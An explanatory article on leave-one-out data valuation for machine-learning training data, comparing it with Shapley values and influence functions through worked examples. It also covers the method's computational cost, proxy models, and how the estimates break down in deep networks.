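# Leave-One-Out Data Valuation: Removing Harmful Data and Where the Method Fails

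## What leave-one-out valuation measures

Leave-one-out data valuation scores each part of the data used to train a machine learning model. An analyst trains the model on all the data and measures its performance, then removes one part, retrains from scratch and measures again. The part's score is the drop in performance. A negative score means the model did better without that part, which suggests leaving it out for good. Researchers have proposed scores of this general kind for cleaning datasets, choosing what data to buy and paying the people who supply it. Diehl and Wilson (2025) list these uses in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* before questioning them.

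The idea comes from statistics. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure, now called Cook's distance, of how far each data point pulls a fitted regression. Cook called refitting with the point deleted "a natural first step" in judging its influence. Machine learning researchers have used deletion as a baseline for data valuation since Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, compared it with the Shapley value, a score from game theory that they preferred.

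### Training data, utility and the two held-out sets

Most of this work uses supervised learning, where the training data are examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it, or a patient's medical history with whether the patient has heart disease. A learning algorithm turns these examples into a model, a rule for producing answers to new inputs. Training on different data with the same algorithm produces a different model.

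A *data source* is whatever the analyst adds or removes as a block, whether a single training example or everything one provider supplied. Ghorbani and Zou use both kinds. In their motivating example, a thousand patients each supply a history and a diagnosis to train a small neural network, and the researchers want to know how to compensate each patient. Each source there is one patient's example. In one of their experiments, each source is a whole health centre, one of 22 across the UK.

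The *utility* of a set of sources S, written V(S), is the performance score of a model trained only on S. For a model that sorts things into categories, the usual score is accuracy, the share of examples it classifies correctly. Finding each V(S) requires running the learning algorithm on S and then testing the resulting model. V(∅) is the utility of having no data. For a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, it is about 50%, the score of random guessing.

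The analyst has to measure performance on examples that were not used for training, since a model may have memorised the answers to its training examples. These held-out examples are split into two sets. The analyst measures V on the *validation set* while computing the values, and uses the *test set* only at the end, to check whether a model trained on the remaining data is better. The validation set cannot fairly serve both purposes. The analyst removes a source because the model scored higher on the validation examples without it, so some improvement on those examples is guaranteed, even if it is due to luck. When Ghorbani and Zou used data values to adapt a model to a new population, they judged the result on examples they had kept out of the valuation.

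Papers use the terms "validation" and "test" loosely. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) describes the usual utility as validation accuracy and, in the next sentence, as accuracy on a hold-out test set. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark for comparing valuation methods, defines leave-one-out values by the change in "test accuracy". The important distinction is whether the examples were used to compute the values.

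### The definition

Let N be the set of all the sources. The *leave-one-out value* of source i is

$$\text{LOO}_i = V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

the utility with everything minus the utility with everything except i. It comes in the units of the utility, so with accuracy it is a number of percentage points. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) calls retraining in this way "the most direct and conceptually faithful approach" to the problem.

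A positive value means the model got worse without the source, so the source was helping. A negative value means the model got better without it, so the source was harmful. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives the usual names for these two kinds of example, proponents and opponents.

A value of zero is harder to interpret. The source may be worthless, or it may be useful but replaceable by something else in the collection. If the score is accuracy, the value may also be zero because accuracy changes in steps. On a validation set of 1,000 examples, the smallest possible change is a tenth of a percentage point, so a source gets exactly zero if removing it shifts the model slightly without flipping any answers.

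The sign of the score also needs checking, because some papers measure loss, a penalty for wrong answers, where lower is better. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* subtracts the loss without the example from the loss with it, so a helpful example gets a negative score. Under that convention, discarding the examples with negative scores would remove the helpful ones.

### An example with four sources

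Suppose a team is training a classifier for a yes-or-no question and has data from four providers, A, B, C and D. With no data, accuracy is 50%. B is nearly a copy of A, so having either or both adds 30 points. C adds 10 points whatever other data is included, and D, which is full of wrong labels, subtracts 4. With all four, accuracy is 50 + 30 + 10 − 4 = 86%.

| Source removed | Accuracy of the model trained on the rest | Leave-one-out value |
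|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 0 |
| B | 86% | 0 |
| C | 76% | 10 |
| D | 90% | −4 |

The method works as intended for D. Its value is negative, the team drops it, and accuracy rises to 90%. The value of C is also right by any standard. The zeros for A and B are correct in that removing either one alone doesn't change accuracy, but a team that discarded both sources because of them would end up at 56%. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the same effect with individual data points. In a small artificial dataset made of clusters, every point that has a neighbour in its cluster gets a value of zero, and only the one isolated point gets a nonzero value.

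The values in the column sum to 6 points, but the data raised accuracy by 36 points, from 50 to 86. The missing 30 points are the contribution of A and B, which is not included in any of the table's values.

### Marginal contributions and the Shapley value

We can see where those points went by measuring what a source adds to collections other than the full one. The *marginal contribution* of source i to a set S of other sources is V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S), the change in utility when i joins S. Source A has eight marginal contributions, one for each combination of B, C and D, including the empty one. A adds 30 to each of the four combinations without B and 0 to each of the four with B.

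The leave-one-out value is one of a source's marginal contributions, the one it makes to the set of all the other sources. Papers sometimes use the label for a different contribution. *DU-Shapley* (2023), which values whole datasets, gives the standard definition but does not follow it in its experiments. Because contributions to large collections tend to be small, it scores each dataset there by what it adds to one randomly drawn set of the others. Under that procedure A would get 30 on some draws and 0 on others, so it is worth checking how a published "leave-one-out" figure was calculated.

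The Shapley value uses all the marginal contributions. Lloyd Shapley, the American game theorist, devised it in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives it in the form that is easiest to picture. The players arrive one at a time in random order, every order being equally likely, and each receives what he or she adds to those already present. The average over all orders is the player's value. With data sources in place of players, and n of them,

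$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ V(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - V(P_i^{\pi}) \right],$$

where π runs over the n! possible orders and P with the marks i and π is the set of sources that come before i in the order π. Many orders put the same set of sources ahead of i, and collecting those together gives an equivalent formula over sets, which Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, print alongside the version with orders:

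$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}} \left[ V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S) \right].$$

Four sources can be added in 24 orders. A comes before B in 12 of them and adds 30 points each time. In the other 12, B is already present and A adds nothing. A's Shapley value is therefore (12 × 30 + 12 × 0) / 24 = 15, and B's is 15 by the same calculation. The formula over sets gives the same value for A. A adds 30 when it joins the empty set, which has weight 1/4, and when it joins {C}, {D} or {C, D}, which have weight 1/12 each. These weights sum to 1/2, and half of 30 is 15. C adds 10 and D subtracts 4 in every order, so their Shapley values are 10 and −4, the same as their leave-one-out values.

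These values sum to 15 + 15 + 10 − 4 = 36, the whole gain, and that is no accident of the numbers. Take any one order, say D, A, C, B. Accuracy goes from 50 to 46, then 76, then 86, then 86 again, and the steps (−4, 30, 10, 0) have to add up to the distance between start and finish. That holds for every order, so it holds for the average. Leave-one-out values have no such property because they do not come from any single order. Each source is scored as though it had arrived last, and four sources cannot all arrive last. (Jia and colleagues set the utility of no data to zero, so that the shares add up to V(N) itself. With a classifier that starts at 50%, what there is to share out is the gain above that.)

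The two totals can differ even when no source is a near-copy or harmful. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game with three players who earn 7, 11 and 14 alone, 18, 21 and 23 in pairs, and 25 together. Averaging over the six orders gives Shapley values of 5⅓, 8⅓ and 11⅓, which sum to 25. The leave-one-out values are 2, 4 and 7, which sum to 13 because each player adds less to a larger group.

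The difference can also be in the opposite direction. In one of Shapley's examples, a landlord owns a cornfield and a number of peasants work it. Under pure competition, each peasant earns the marginal product of labour at full production, which is the crop that would be lost if one labourer stayed at home. This wage is the peasant's leave-one-out value. Shapley points out that it may be greater or less than the peasant's share under the averaging rule, depending on the shape of the curve that relates crop to labour.

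Leave-one-out satisfies the three conditions that Ghorbani and Zou list for an equitable valuation, although they say it fails them. The first is that a source that never changes performance, whichever set it joins, should get zero. Leave-one-out gives it zero because it changes nothing when it joins the full collection. The second is that sources that are interchangeable in every set should get the same value, and they do, because removing either leaves equally good data behind. The third is that when the performance score is a sum of separate scores, a source's value should be the sum of its values for each. This holds because the difference between two sums is the sum of the differences. Leave-one-out does fail a further condition, efficiency, which requires the values to add up to the total. Shapley's 1967 paper names efficiency among the postulates that single out the Shapley value,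 and without it the conditions do not pick out a single method.

Wang and Jia describe the remaining family, which game theorists call *semivalues*. Every semivalue is a weighted average of a source's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the set the source joins. The Shapley value gives each size the same total weight. In Diehl and Wilson's version of the definition, leave-one-out puts all its weight on the only set of size n − 1 that the source can join.

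How much the missing efficiency condition matters depends on the purpose. Wang and Jia report the argument that efficiency is inessential in machine learning, because utility is seldom money and tasks such as finding bad data need only a ranking. That seems right but incomplete. *Trimming* removes the sources with negative values and retrains on the rest, so only the sign matters, and the two methods agree on D. They differ on A and B, where one gives 15 and the other gives 0.

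### A value belongs to a source in a context

These numbers depend on more than the source itself. Ghorbani and Zou state that a value also depends on the rest of the training data, the learning algorithm and the performance measure, and they regard this dependence as desirable.

The other data in the collection have the most visible effect on a leave-one-out value. If B withdraws, A's value rises from 0 to 30, although A is unchanged. If a fifth provider supplies a copy of C, C's value falls from 10 to 0. Wang and Jia state that adding points similar to a given one tends to lower its value. A leave-one-out score therefore applies only to the collection on which it was computed, and each removal makes the remaining scores, strictly speaking, out of date.

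The algorithm matters because different models use different features of the same data. A patient's record may be important to a logistic regression, which weighs each factor and adds up the results, but unimportant to a neural network. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that the model's architecture also matters, as does even the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

The narrowness of leave-one-out valuation is an advantage on this point. Diehl and Wilson imagine an analyst who fits an ordinary linear regression to 1,000 records with 100 variables. The Shapley value requires the utility of every subset, including subsets with fewer than 100 records, for which the standard method has no unique solution. The analyst must choose how to value these small subsets, for example by using a modified regression or by assigning them the same utility as no data. Both choices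 are defensible, and they can produce quite different Shapley values even though the model the analyst actually uses, trained on all 1,000 records, stays the same. This choice does not affect leave-one-out values, which require training only on 1,000 records and on 999.

Leave-one-out values depend on the choice of performance measure. Suppose that the four-source classifier screens for a disease, and that 10 of the 100 patients in the validation set have it. Without source D, the model labels everyone healthy and is 90% accurate. With D, it finds 8 of the 10 sick patients but raises 12 false alarms, so its accuracy is 86%. Measured by accuracy, D is worth −4 points and should be removed. But a model that labels everyone healthy is useless for screening, and the F1 score, a common alternative to accuracy, reflects this. F1 combines the share of sick patients found with the share of alarms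 that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 without D and about 0.53 with it, so D has a large positive value under F1, even though the data and algorithm are the same.

In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of performance measure changes the ranking of real data points. They computed Shapley values on eight public datasets, once with accuracy and once with F1, and compared the two rankings by a rank correlation that is 1 when they match and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.95 on Breast, but −0.19 on Titanic and −0.47 on Credit, where points ranked high under one measure tended to rank low under the other. The Banzhaf value, a semivalue that weights every subset equally, gave higher correlations on most of the datasets, including Titanic (0.94) and Credit (0.87), but a lower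 correlation on one. The comparison did not include leave-one-out, so these figures do not show how often its rankings change with the measure.

A training example's value also depends on which validation examples are used to measure performance. Stanford HAI's *Quantifying the Value of Data* (2021) describes an experiment in which Ghorbani and Zou valued a face recognition system's training images by how well the system performed on the more varied population it was used on. Images of women and minorities had the highest Shapley values, and images of white men, who were over-represented in the training data, had the lowest. Zou told Stanford HAI that such a value "isn't permanent and persistent". For example, he said, blood sugar should be worth more than blood pressure for predicting diabetes, but perhaps less for predicting heart disease.

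## The cost of retraining once per source

To compute leave-one-out values for n data sources, an analyst trains one model on all the data and one without each source in turn, then subtracts each of the later models' scores from the first model's. This takes n + 1 training runs, or 17 for 16 sources, if every run starts from scratch with the same settings. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, also assume fixed settings when they count model fits, and note that searching for the best settings adds more. With 16 sources, trying ten settings for each collection would take 170 runs, and running each of the original 17 five times to average out randomness in training would take 85.

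Computing the exact Shapley value requires the utility of every subset of the sources. Sixteen sources have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets, counting the empty one. At ten minutes a run, leave-one-out takes just under three hours and the exact Shapley computation takes about 455 days. Each additional source adds one run to leave-one-out and doubles the number of runs for the exact Shapley value.

### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

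Ghorbani and Zou avoid most of those runs by sampling. They put the sources in a random order, train on the first source alone, then on the first two, and so on, and record how much the score changes at each step. Each pass gives one marginal contribution per source. They repeat this with new random orders until each source's average contribution stabilizes.

They also cut each pass short. Scores tend to level off as the training set grows, so once the score comes within a set tolerance of V(N), the procedure stops training and records zero for every source left in that order. They base the tolerance on the noise in the score, which they estimate by resampling the held-out examples and measuring how much the score varies. On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points, small enough for an exact computation, the estimates had a correlation of 0.984 to 0.995 with the true Shapley values. Stopping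 earlier loses some accuracy. When they trained on only the first quarter of each order, the ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with the one from full passes.

Truncation can also hide a harmful source. Suppose a pass adds the four providers from the earlier example in the order A, C, D, B, with a tolerance of five points. Accuracy reaches 90% after A and C, which is within five points of the final 86%, so the pass stops there. D gets a zero instead of −4, the value someone trimming the data would need to identify it as harmful.

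Suppose the 16 sources are of equal size and training time is proportional to the amount of data. Leave-one-out then takes as much training time as 16 full-size runs: one on all the data, plus 16 that each use fifteen-sixteenths of it. Once V(N) is known, the sampled version takes the equivalent of 7.5 full-size runs for each random order, because the remaining runs use only part of the data. Two random orders, including the run for V(N), therefore take as much training time as leave-one-out, and 64 orders without truncation take about 30 times as much.

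Watson, Kujawa and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation*, reduce the computation needed for sampling by concentrating on small subsets. They rely on the stability of some common kinds of model, such as regularised logistic regression, for which adding one example to a training set of size k can change the loss by at most a constant divided by k. Large subsets therefore have little effect on the average and need few samples. The paper also defines a variant that uses only small to medium subsets, skipping the tiniest because models trained on them are mostly noise. This variant ran up to 9.9 times faster than ordinary sampling, and its values correlated with the ordinary estimates at 0.84 to 0.98.

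The same bound is unfavorable for leave-one-out on individual examples, because each run trains on nearly all the data, and at that size training is slowest and one example's effect is smallest. The problem is milder when each source is a provider who supplied a sixteenth of the data.

### When n + 1 runs are affordable

Leave-one-out takes little compute when there are few sources and the model trains quickly. The runs don't depend on each other, so an analyst with 17 machines can finish 17 runs in the time the longest one takes. Running them in parallel doesn't reduce the total compute.

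Retraining once per source becomes impractical with many sources. A million documents require a million and one runs, including one on the full dataset, which would take nearly two years even at a minute each. The usual solution is to group the sources. Ghorbani and Zou divided the patients in a hospital readmission dataset, with 60,000 training records, into 146 groups by gender, race and age, and valued the groups. Leave-one-out on those groups would take 147 runs instead of 60,001. The results are less detailed, because a group with a positive value may still contain harmful records.

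For a very expensive model, grouping the data does not reduce the cost enough. Seventeen runs cost roughly seventeen times as much as one, and few developers could justify spending that much to value their data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu, et al., 2025) calls even one full-scale run per candidate dataset "prohibitively expensive". Developers of large language models instead train small models, called *proxy models*, as stand-ins for the full-size one.

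### Small models in place of the large one

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each new data source with smaller models and shorter runs, drawing half of the training data from an established mixture and half from the new source. This measures the effect of adding a large amount of the source to an older mixture, which differs from the source's leave-one-out value. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compared mixtures of German text on a model built to a 1.7-billion-parameter recipe before training a 30-billion-parameter model. Its developers used the small runs to choose a family of mixtures and did not expect the runs to predict the large model's performance.

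There is fairly encouraging evidence that small models can stand in for large ones when comparing training data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different training sets and compared their losses on six tests. The losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of models with 760 million, and the smaller models took 175 times less computing. Small models' losses could track the large model's even on tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 370 times less computing, tracked the large model poorly on two of the six tests. However, six of the ten training sets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and sets that different are easier to tell apart than a full collection and the same collection with one source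 removed.

Wang and colleagues came closer to the leave-one-out case. Six of their 23 training mixtures were the Pile, a large text collection, with one domain left out. They ranked all 23 with small proxy models, then again with larger models whose settings they tuned separately for each mixture. At the usual learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment during training), the two rankings had a correlation below 0.75. When they cut the proxies' learning rate well below that, the correlation rose above 0.92. Their explanation is that when adjustments are tiny, a dataset's effect depends mainly on whether its adjustments point in the direction that lowers the validation loss. Larger adjustments bring in the curvature of the loss, which can reverse the order of two datasets.

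This fix takes little compute and is probably worth adopting. Still, the correlations pool all 23 mixtures, including different web corpora, and a good overall ranking does not guarantee the right sign for the effect of dropping a single domain. The amount of training text also depended on model size, so dropping a domain changed the mix but not the total.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, apply leave-one-source-out to the pricing of language-model data. Their proxy, far smaller than any of these, is a logistic regression on 256 features computed from the words in each text, not a language model. They took 12 training examples from each of three public datasets, covering general instructions, mathematics and code, and divided each set of 12 into four sources of about three examples. They removed each source in turn, retrained the proxy and recorded the change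 in its score.

The main result is a rank correlation of 0.986 between these values and what the paper calls realised utility. Realised utility is also a leave-one-source-out gain, computed from the same proxy's score. Xu and colleagues say the agreement measures "internal consistency" and does not validate the values on a target language model. The experiment did not train a language model, so it cannot show that one would rank the sources the same way. The rival methods' low correlations are limited by the same reference. Shapley values, for example, had a correlation of −0.042 with this leave-one-out score, which shows only that the two methods ranked the sources differently.

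Xu and colleagues also estimate gains for the larger model by multiplying the proxy's gains by a power of the ratio between the two scales. The multiplier is positive and the same for every source, so it cannot change the ranking or the sign of any value. The signs look odd, because the top-ranked source for each of the three domains has a listed gain of about −0.013. If the best source is below zero, so are all the others, and trimming would discard the whole collection.

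### An exact shortcut for linear regression

Ordinary linear regression does not need this retraining, because a single fit is enough to compute the effect of removing any point. It predicts a number by fitting a line (or, with several inputs, a plane) that minimizes the sum of squared errors on the training data.

The shortcut needs two quantities for each training point i. The *residual* is the point's error in the full fit, e_i = y_i − ŷ_i, where y_i is the true answer and ŷ_i the fitted one. The *leverage* h_i measures how strongly the point pulls the line towards itself: if y_i rose by 1, the fitted value at that point would rise by h_i. It depends only on the inputs. For a straight line,

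$$h_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_i - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2},$$

where x̄ is the average input, so points far from the average have more leverage. (In general h_i = x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i, where X is the table of inputs with one row per point.) Now let ŷ₍ᵢ₎ be the prediction for point i from a line fitted without it. The leave-one-out residual is

$$y_i - \hat{y}_{(i)} = \frac{e_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

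*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, gives a proof by matrix algebra, but a shorter argument also works. Suppose we fit the line without point i, then put the point back with y_i replaced by ŷ₍ᵢ₎, the line's value there. The line is still the best fit to the other points and has no error on this one, so refitting to all the points leaves it unchanged. Let r = y_i − ŷ₍ᵢ₎. Lowering y_i by r lowers the fitted value there by h_i r, so ŷ₍ᵢ₎ = ŷ_i − h_i r. Subtracting both sides from y_i gives r = e_i + h_i r, so r = e_i / (1 − h_i). The formula fails only when h_i = 1, in which case the remaining points do not determine a unique fit.

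A least-squares line fit to the four training points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) has slope 1.9 and intercept −0.6. It predicts 5.1 for the last point, which leaves a residual of 0.9. The average input is 1.5, and the squared distances from it sum to 5, so the last point's leverage is 1/4 + 2.25/5 = 0.7. Its leave-one-out residual is therefore 0.9 / (1 − 0.7) = 3. Refitting without the last point gives the same result, because the other three points lie on the line y = x, which predicts 3 where the true value is 6.

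Turning this into a data value requires a validation set. Here it is the single point (4, 4), and the utility is minus the squared error, so higher is better. The line fitted to all the points predicts 7, which gives a squared error of 9 and a utility of −9. Without (3, 6), the line predicts 4, and both the error and the utility are 0. The value of (3, 6) is −9 − 0 = −9.

| Point removed | Residual in the full fit | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual | Prediction at x = 4 without it | Leave-one-out value |
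|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| (1, 1) | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.43 | 7 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | −1.2 | 0.3 | −1.71 | 7.86 | 5.88 |
| (3, 6) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3 | 4 | −9 |

The residuals in the full fit would have led us to blame the wrong point. The largest belongs to (2, 2), because (3, 6) pulls the line towards itself and so shrinks its own residual. Dividing each residual by 1 − h_i corrects for this pull.

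The sign of the value, though, depends on the validation point. If that point were (4, 8), the squared error would be 1 for the line fitted to all four points and 16 for the line fitted without (3, 6), so (3, 6) would have a value of +15. Four points are too few to tell whether (3, 6) is a recording error or the start of an upward curve.

The same textbook extends the shortcut to removing a whole block of points at once, with a matrix of leverages replacing h_i, so an analyst can value a provider's entire contribution without refitting. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves the formula for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients. The formula keeps its form, with the penalty included in the leverage.

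### Cook's distance and PRESS

Two older statistics use the same ingredients. Cook's distance adds up the squared changes in all the fitted values when point i is removed, and divides by the number of coefficients p times the estimated noise variance s². The shortcut turns it into

$$D_i = \frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2} \cdot \frac{h_i}{(1 - h_i)^2}.$$

In the example, p is 2 and s² is 1.35, and the four Cook's distances are 1.04, 0.02, 0.33 and 2.33. The last point has the largest distance, as it should. But the second-largest belongs to (0, 0), whose removal makes the prediction at x = 4 worse. Cook's distance is never negative. It measures how far the fit moves but not whether the move is an improvement, so it can be used to find points worth inspecting but not to decide which to discard.

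PRESS, the predicted residual error sum of squares, is the sum of the squared leave-one-out residuals. *Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training* (2022) credits it to Allen's work in the 1970s. For the four points, PRESS is 16.1, while the squared residuals of the full fit sum to only 2.7, because testing a line on the points used to fit it makes the error look too small. PRESS is a form of *leave-one-out cross-validation*, which refits the model without each point and tests it on the omitted point to estimate how well the method predicts new cases. Leave-one-out valuation does the same refitting but tests every refitted model on the same validation set, which gives each point a score.

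The exact formula requires the fitted values to be linear in the training answers. This isn't true of logistic regression or neural networks, so the analyst must either retrain or use an approximation such as an influence function.

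## Estimating the value without retraining

Most models have no exact shortcut like the one for linear regression, but the effect of removing an example can be approximated with an *influence function*. This uses calculus to estimate, from a single trained model, how that model would change if one example had been left out of training. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to study how far a few bad data points can distort a result. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

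### Deriving the estimate

We can estimate the effect of deleting an example by lowering its training weight very slightly, calculating how fast the model changes, and extrapolating to a weight of zero.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let ℓ(z, θ) be the model's loss on example z. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples,

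$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(z_j, \theta).$$

The derivation uses two kinds of derivative. The *gradient* of a loss, written ∇, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. At the minimum of the average loss R, every number in its gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower R further. The *Hessian* of R, written H, is a square table of second derivatives, which give how fast each number in the gradient changes as each parameter changes. It measures curvature, or how sharply R rises as the parameters move away from the minimum.

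Now give example z_i a little extra weight ε, and let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimise R(θ) + ε ℓ(z_i, θ). Each example already has weight 1/n in R, so setting ε = −1/n removes z_i completely. The gradient at the new minimum is again zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiate this with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term becomes H times the rate at which the parameters move, and the second leaves only the example's gradient:

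$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

Multiplying this rate by −1/n gives the estimated change in the parameters when z_i is removed, (1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓ(z_i, θ̂).

To turn that into a data value, take the utility to be minus the validation loss, L_val. The leave-one-out value is then the rise in validation loss when the example goes. For a small change in the parameters, that rise is roughly the validation gradient multiplied by the change:

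$$\text{LOO}_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta).$$

The value is positive when fitting the example also lowers the validation loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters, so an example has more influence if it pushes them in a direction that the other examples barely constrain. The formula needs a utility that changes smoothly, so it cannot use accuracy, which changes in steps.

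Computing this estimate takes much less computation than retraining, as long as we don't write out the full Hessian. The Hessian has about 61 million entries for a model with 7,840 parameters, and a trillion for a model with a million. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by solving for the product H⁻¹∇L_val with methods that only multiply H by a vector, which takes about as much computation per example as a gradient. They solve for this product once for a given validation loss. Each training example then needs only its own gradient and a dot product with the result.

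### How far the estimate falls short on four points

The regression on (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) shows what the extrapolation misses. The fitted line has slope 1.9 and intercept −0.6, and removing (3, 6) changes them to 1 and 0. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for (3, 6) is −1.8 for the intercept and −5.4 for the slope, and the Hessian has rows (2, 3) and (3, 7). The estimated change is

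$$\frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 3\\ 3 & 7\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}-1.8\\ -5.4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.18\\ -0.27\end{pmatrix}.$$

The influence function therefore predicts that the slope falls by 0.27, to 1.63, when it actually falls by 0.9, to 1.0. The predicted drop is 0.3 times the true one. Since 1 − h is 0.3 for this point, dividing the predicted drop by 1 − h would have given the true drop.

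The error arises because the formula keeps the Hessian fixed, even though the Hessian includes curvature that the point itself contributes. As the point's weight falls, the curvature falls too, so each further reduction in weight moves the line more. Halving the weight of (3, 6) lowers the slope by 0.21, and removing the other half lowers it by a further 0.69. A low-leverage point contributes little of the curvature, so removing it barely changes the Hessian. A high-leverage point contributes most of the curvature in its own direction, so the influence function understates the effect of removing it.

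The table applies the estimate to the data values, using the same validation point as before, (4, 4).

| Point removed | Leverage | Influence estimate | Estimate divided by 1 − h | True leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.7 | 1.8 | 6 | 7 |
| (1, 1) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0.3 | 3.6 | 5.14 | 5.88 |
| (3, 6) | 0.7 | −5.4 | −18 | −9 |

The plain estimate gets every sign right but ranks (2, 2) above (0, 0), when the true order is the reverse. Dividing by 1 − h restores the order but overshoots for (3, 6), because the formula still treats the validation loss as a straight line, which would take the squared error from 9 to an impossible −9. Correcting the parameters first and then recomputing the loss gives the exact value of −9. The division never changes a sign, so a team that only wants to remove points with negative values would remove the same points with or without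 it.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, extend this correction beyond linear regression. They recompute the Hessian with the example removed, which for logistic regression again means dividing by 1 − h, though the leverage h now also depends on how uncertain the model's prediction for the example is. They compared the estimates with real refits on five classification tasks using images, emails and sound recordings. The plain influence function typically underestimated the change, while the rescaled one stayed close to the refit results with little extra computation.

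The correction matters more when there are fewer examples per parameter. In linear regression the leverages sum to the number of parameters, so the average correction is about a tenth of a percent with a thousand examples per parameter and roughly a factor of two with two. Rubinstein and Hopkins saw the same pattern in a set of film reviews, where the two estimates agreed while examples far outnumbered parameters and diverged as the set shrank. In another test, they added a picture of a car labelled as a truck to the training data, and the plain estimate understated the effect of removing it. This is a drawback for anyone using influence functions to look for harmful examples.

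### Why neural networks break the derivation

The derivation assumes that the average loss has one minimum and that training reaches it, but neither is true of most deep networks. Their loss has many minima of similar quality, and where training ends up depends on the random starting parameters. Retraining without an example can therefore produce a quite different model, while the influence function describes only a small shift from the model already trained.

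A network's loss may also be flat in some directions, so that the Hessian H has no inverse, or curve downwards, so that the inverse makes no sense for a minimum. Researchers usually make the calculation possible by adding a small positive number, called damping, to the diagonal of H, but this also pulls the estimated parameters towards the model's current ones.

Developers also tend to stop training before the gradient reaches zero. If they then remove an example and train longer, much of the change comes from the extra training. Finally, the formula uses only the finished model, so it gives two identical examples the same value even if the model saw one at the start of training and the other at the end.

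### Early tests against retraining

Koh and Liang's results looked promising. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), chose a test image the model got wrong, and retrained without each of the 500 examples with the largest estimated influence, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters whose training had not converged, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples. To save time, they retrained this network by continuing from its existing parameters, which is the kind of retraining influence functions are best suited to predict.

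Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the success did not carry over well to larger networks. They first trained a network on the Iris flower dataset that was small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

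The experiment on the digit images used the 40 training examples with the largest estimates for the test image with the highest loss. The rank correlation was 0.87 for the same small network that Koh and Liang had used, but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier. Results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, were better for some networks and varied a lot with the test image. The correlation for ResNet-50 there was 0.36 for the highest-loss image and 0.09 for one of median loss. Weight decay did not always help, either. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for the 13-layer VGG13 network was 0.73 without it and 0.63 with it.

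The largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images. For two randomly chosen test images, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted that retraining was a reliable baseline. When they trained the original model for two more passes over all the data, the loss on one of the two test images changed by 0.68, enough to hide the effect of a single training image.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) investigated why influence estimates differ from retraining. They split the gap into parts, including the starting point of retraining, the damping, early stopping and the straight-line extrapolation, and measured each on models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. For logistic regression, every part was small. For the neural networks, the first three made up most of the gap, and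 the extrapolation contributed little.

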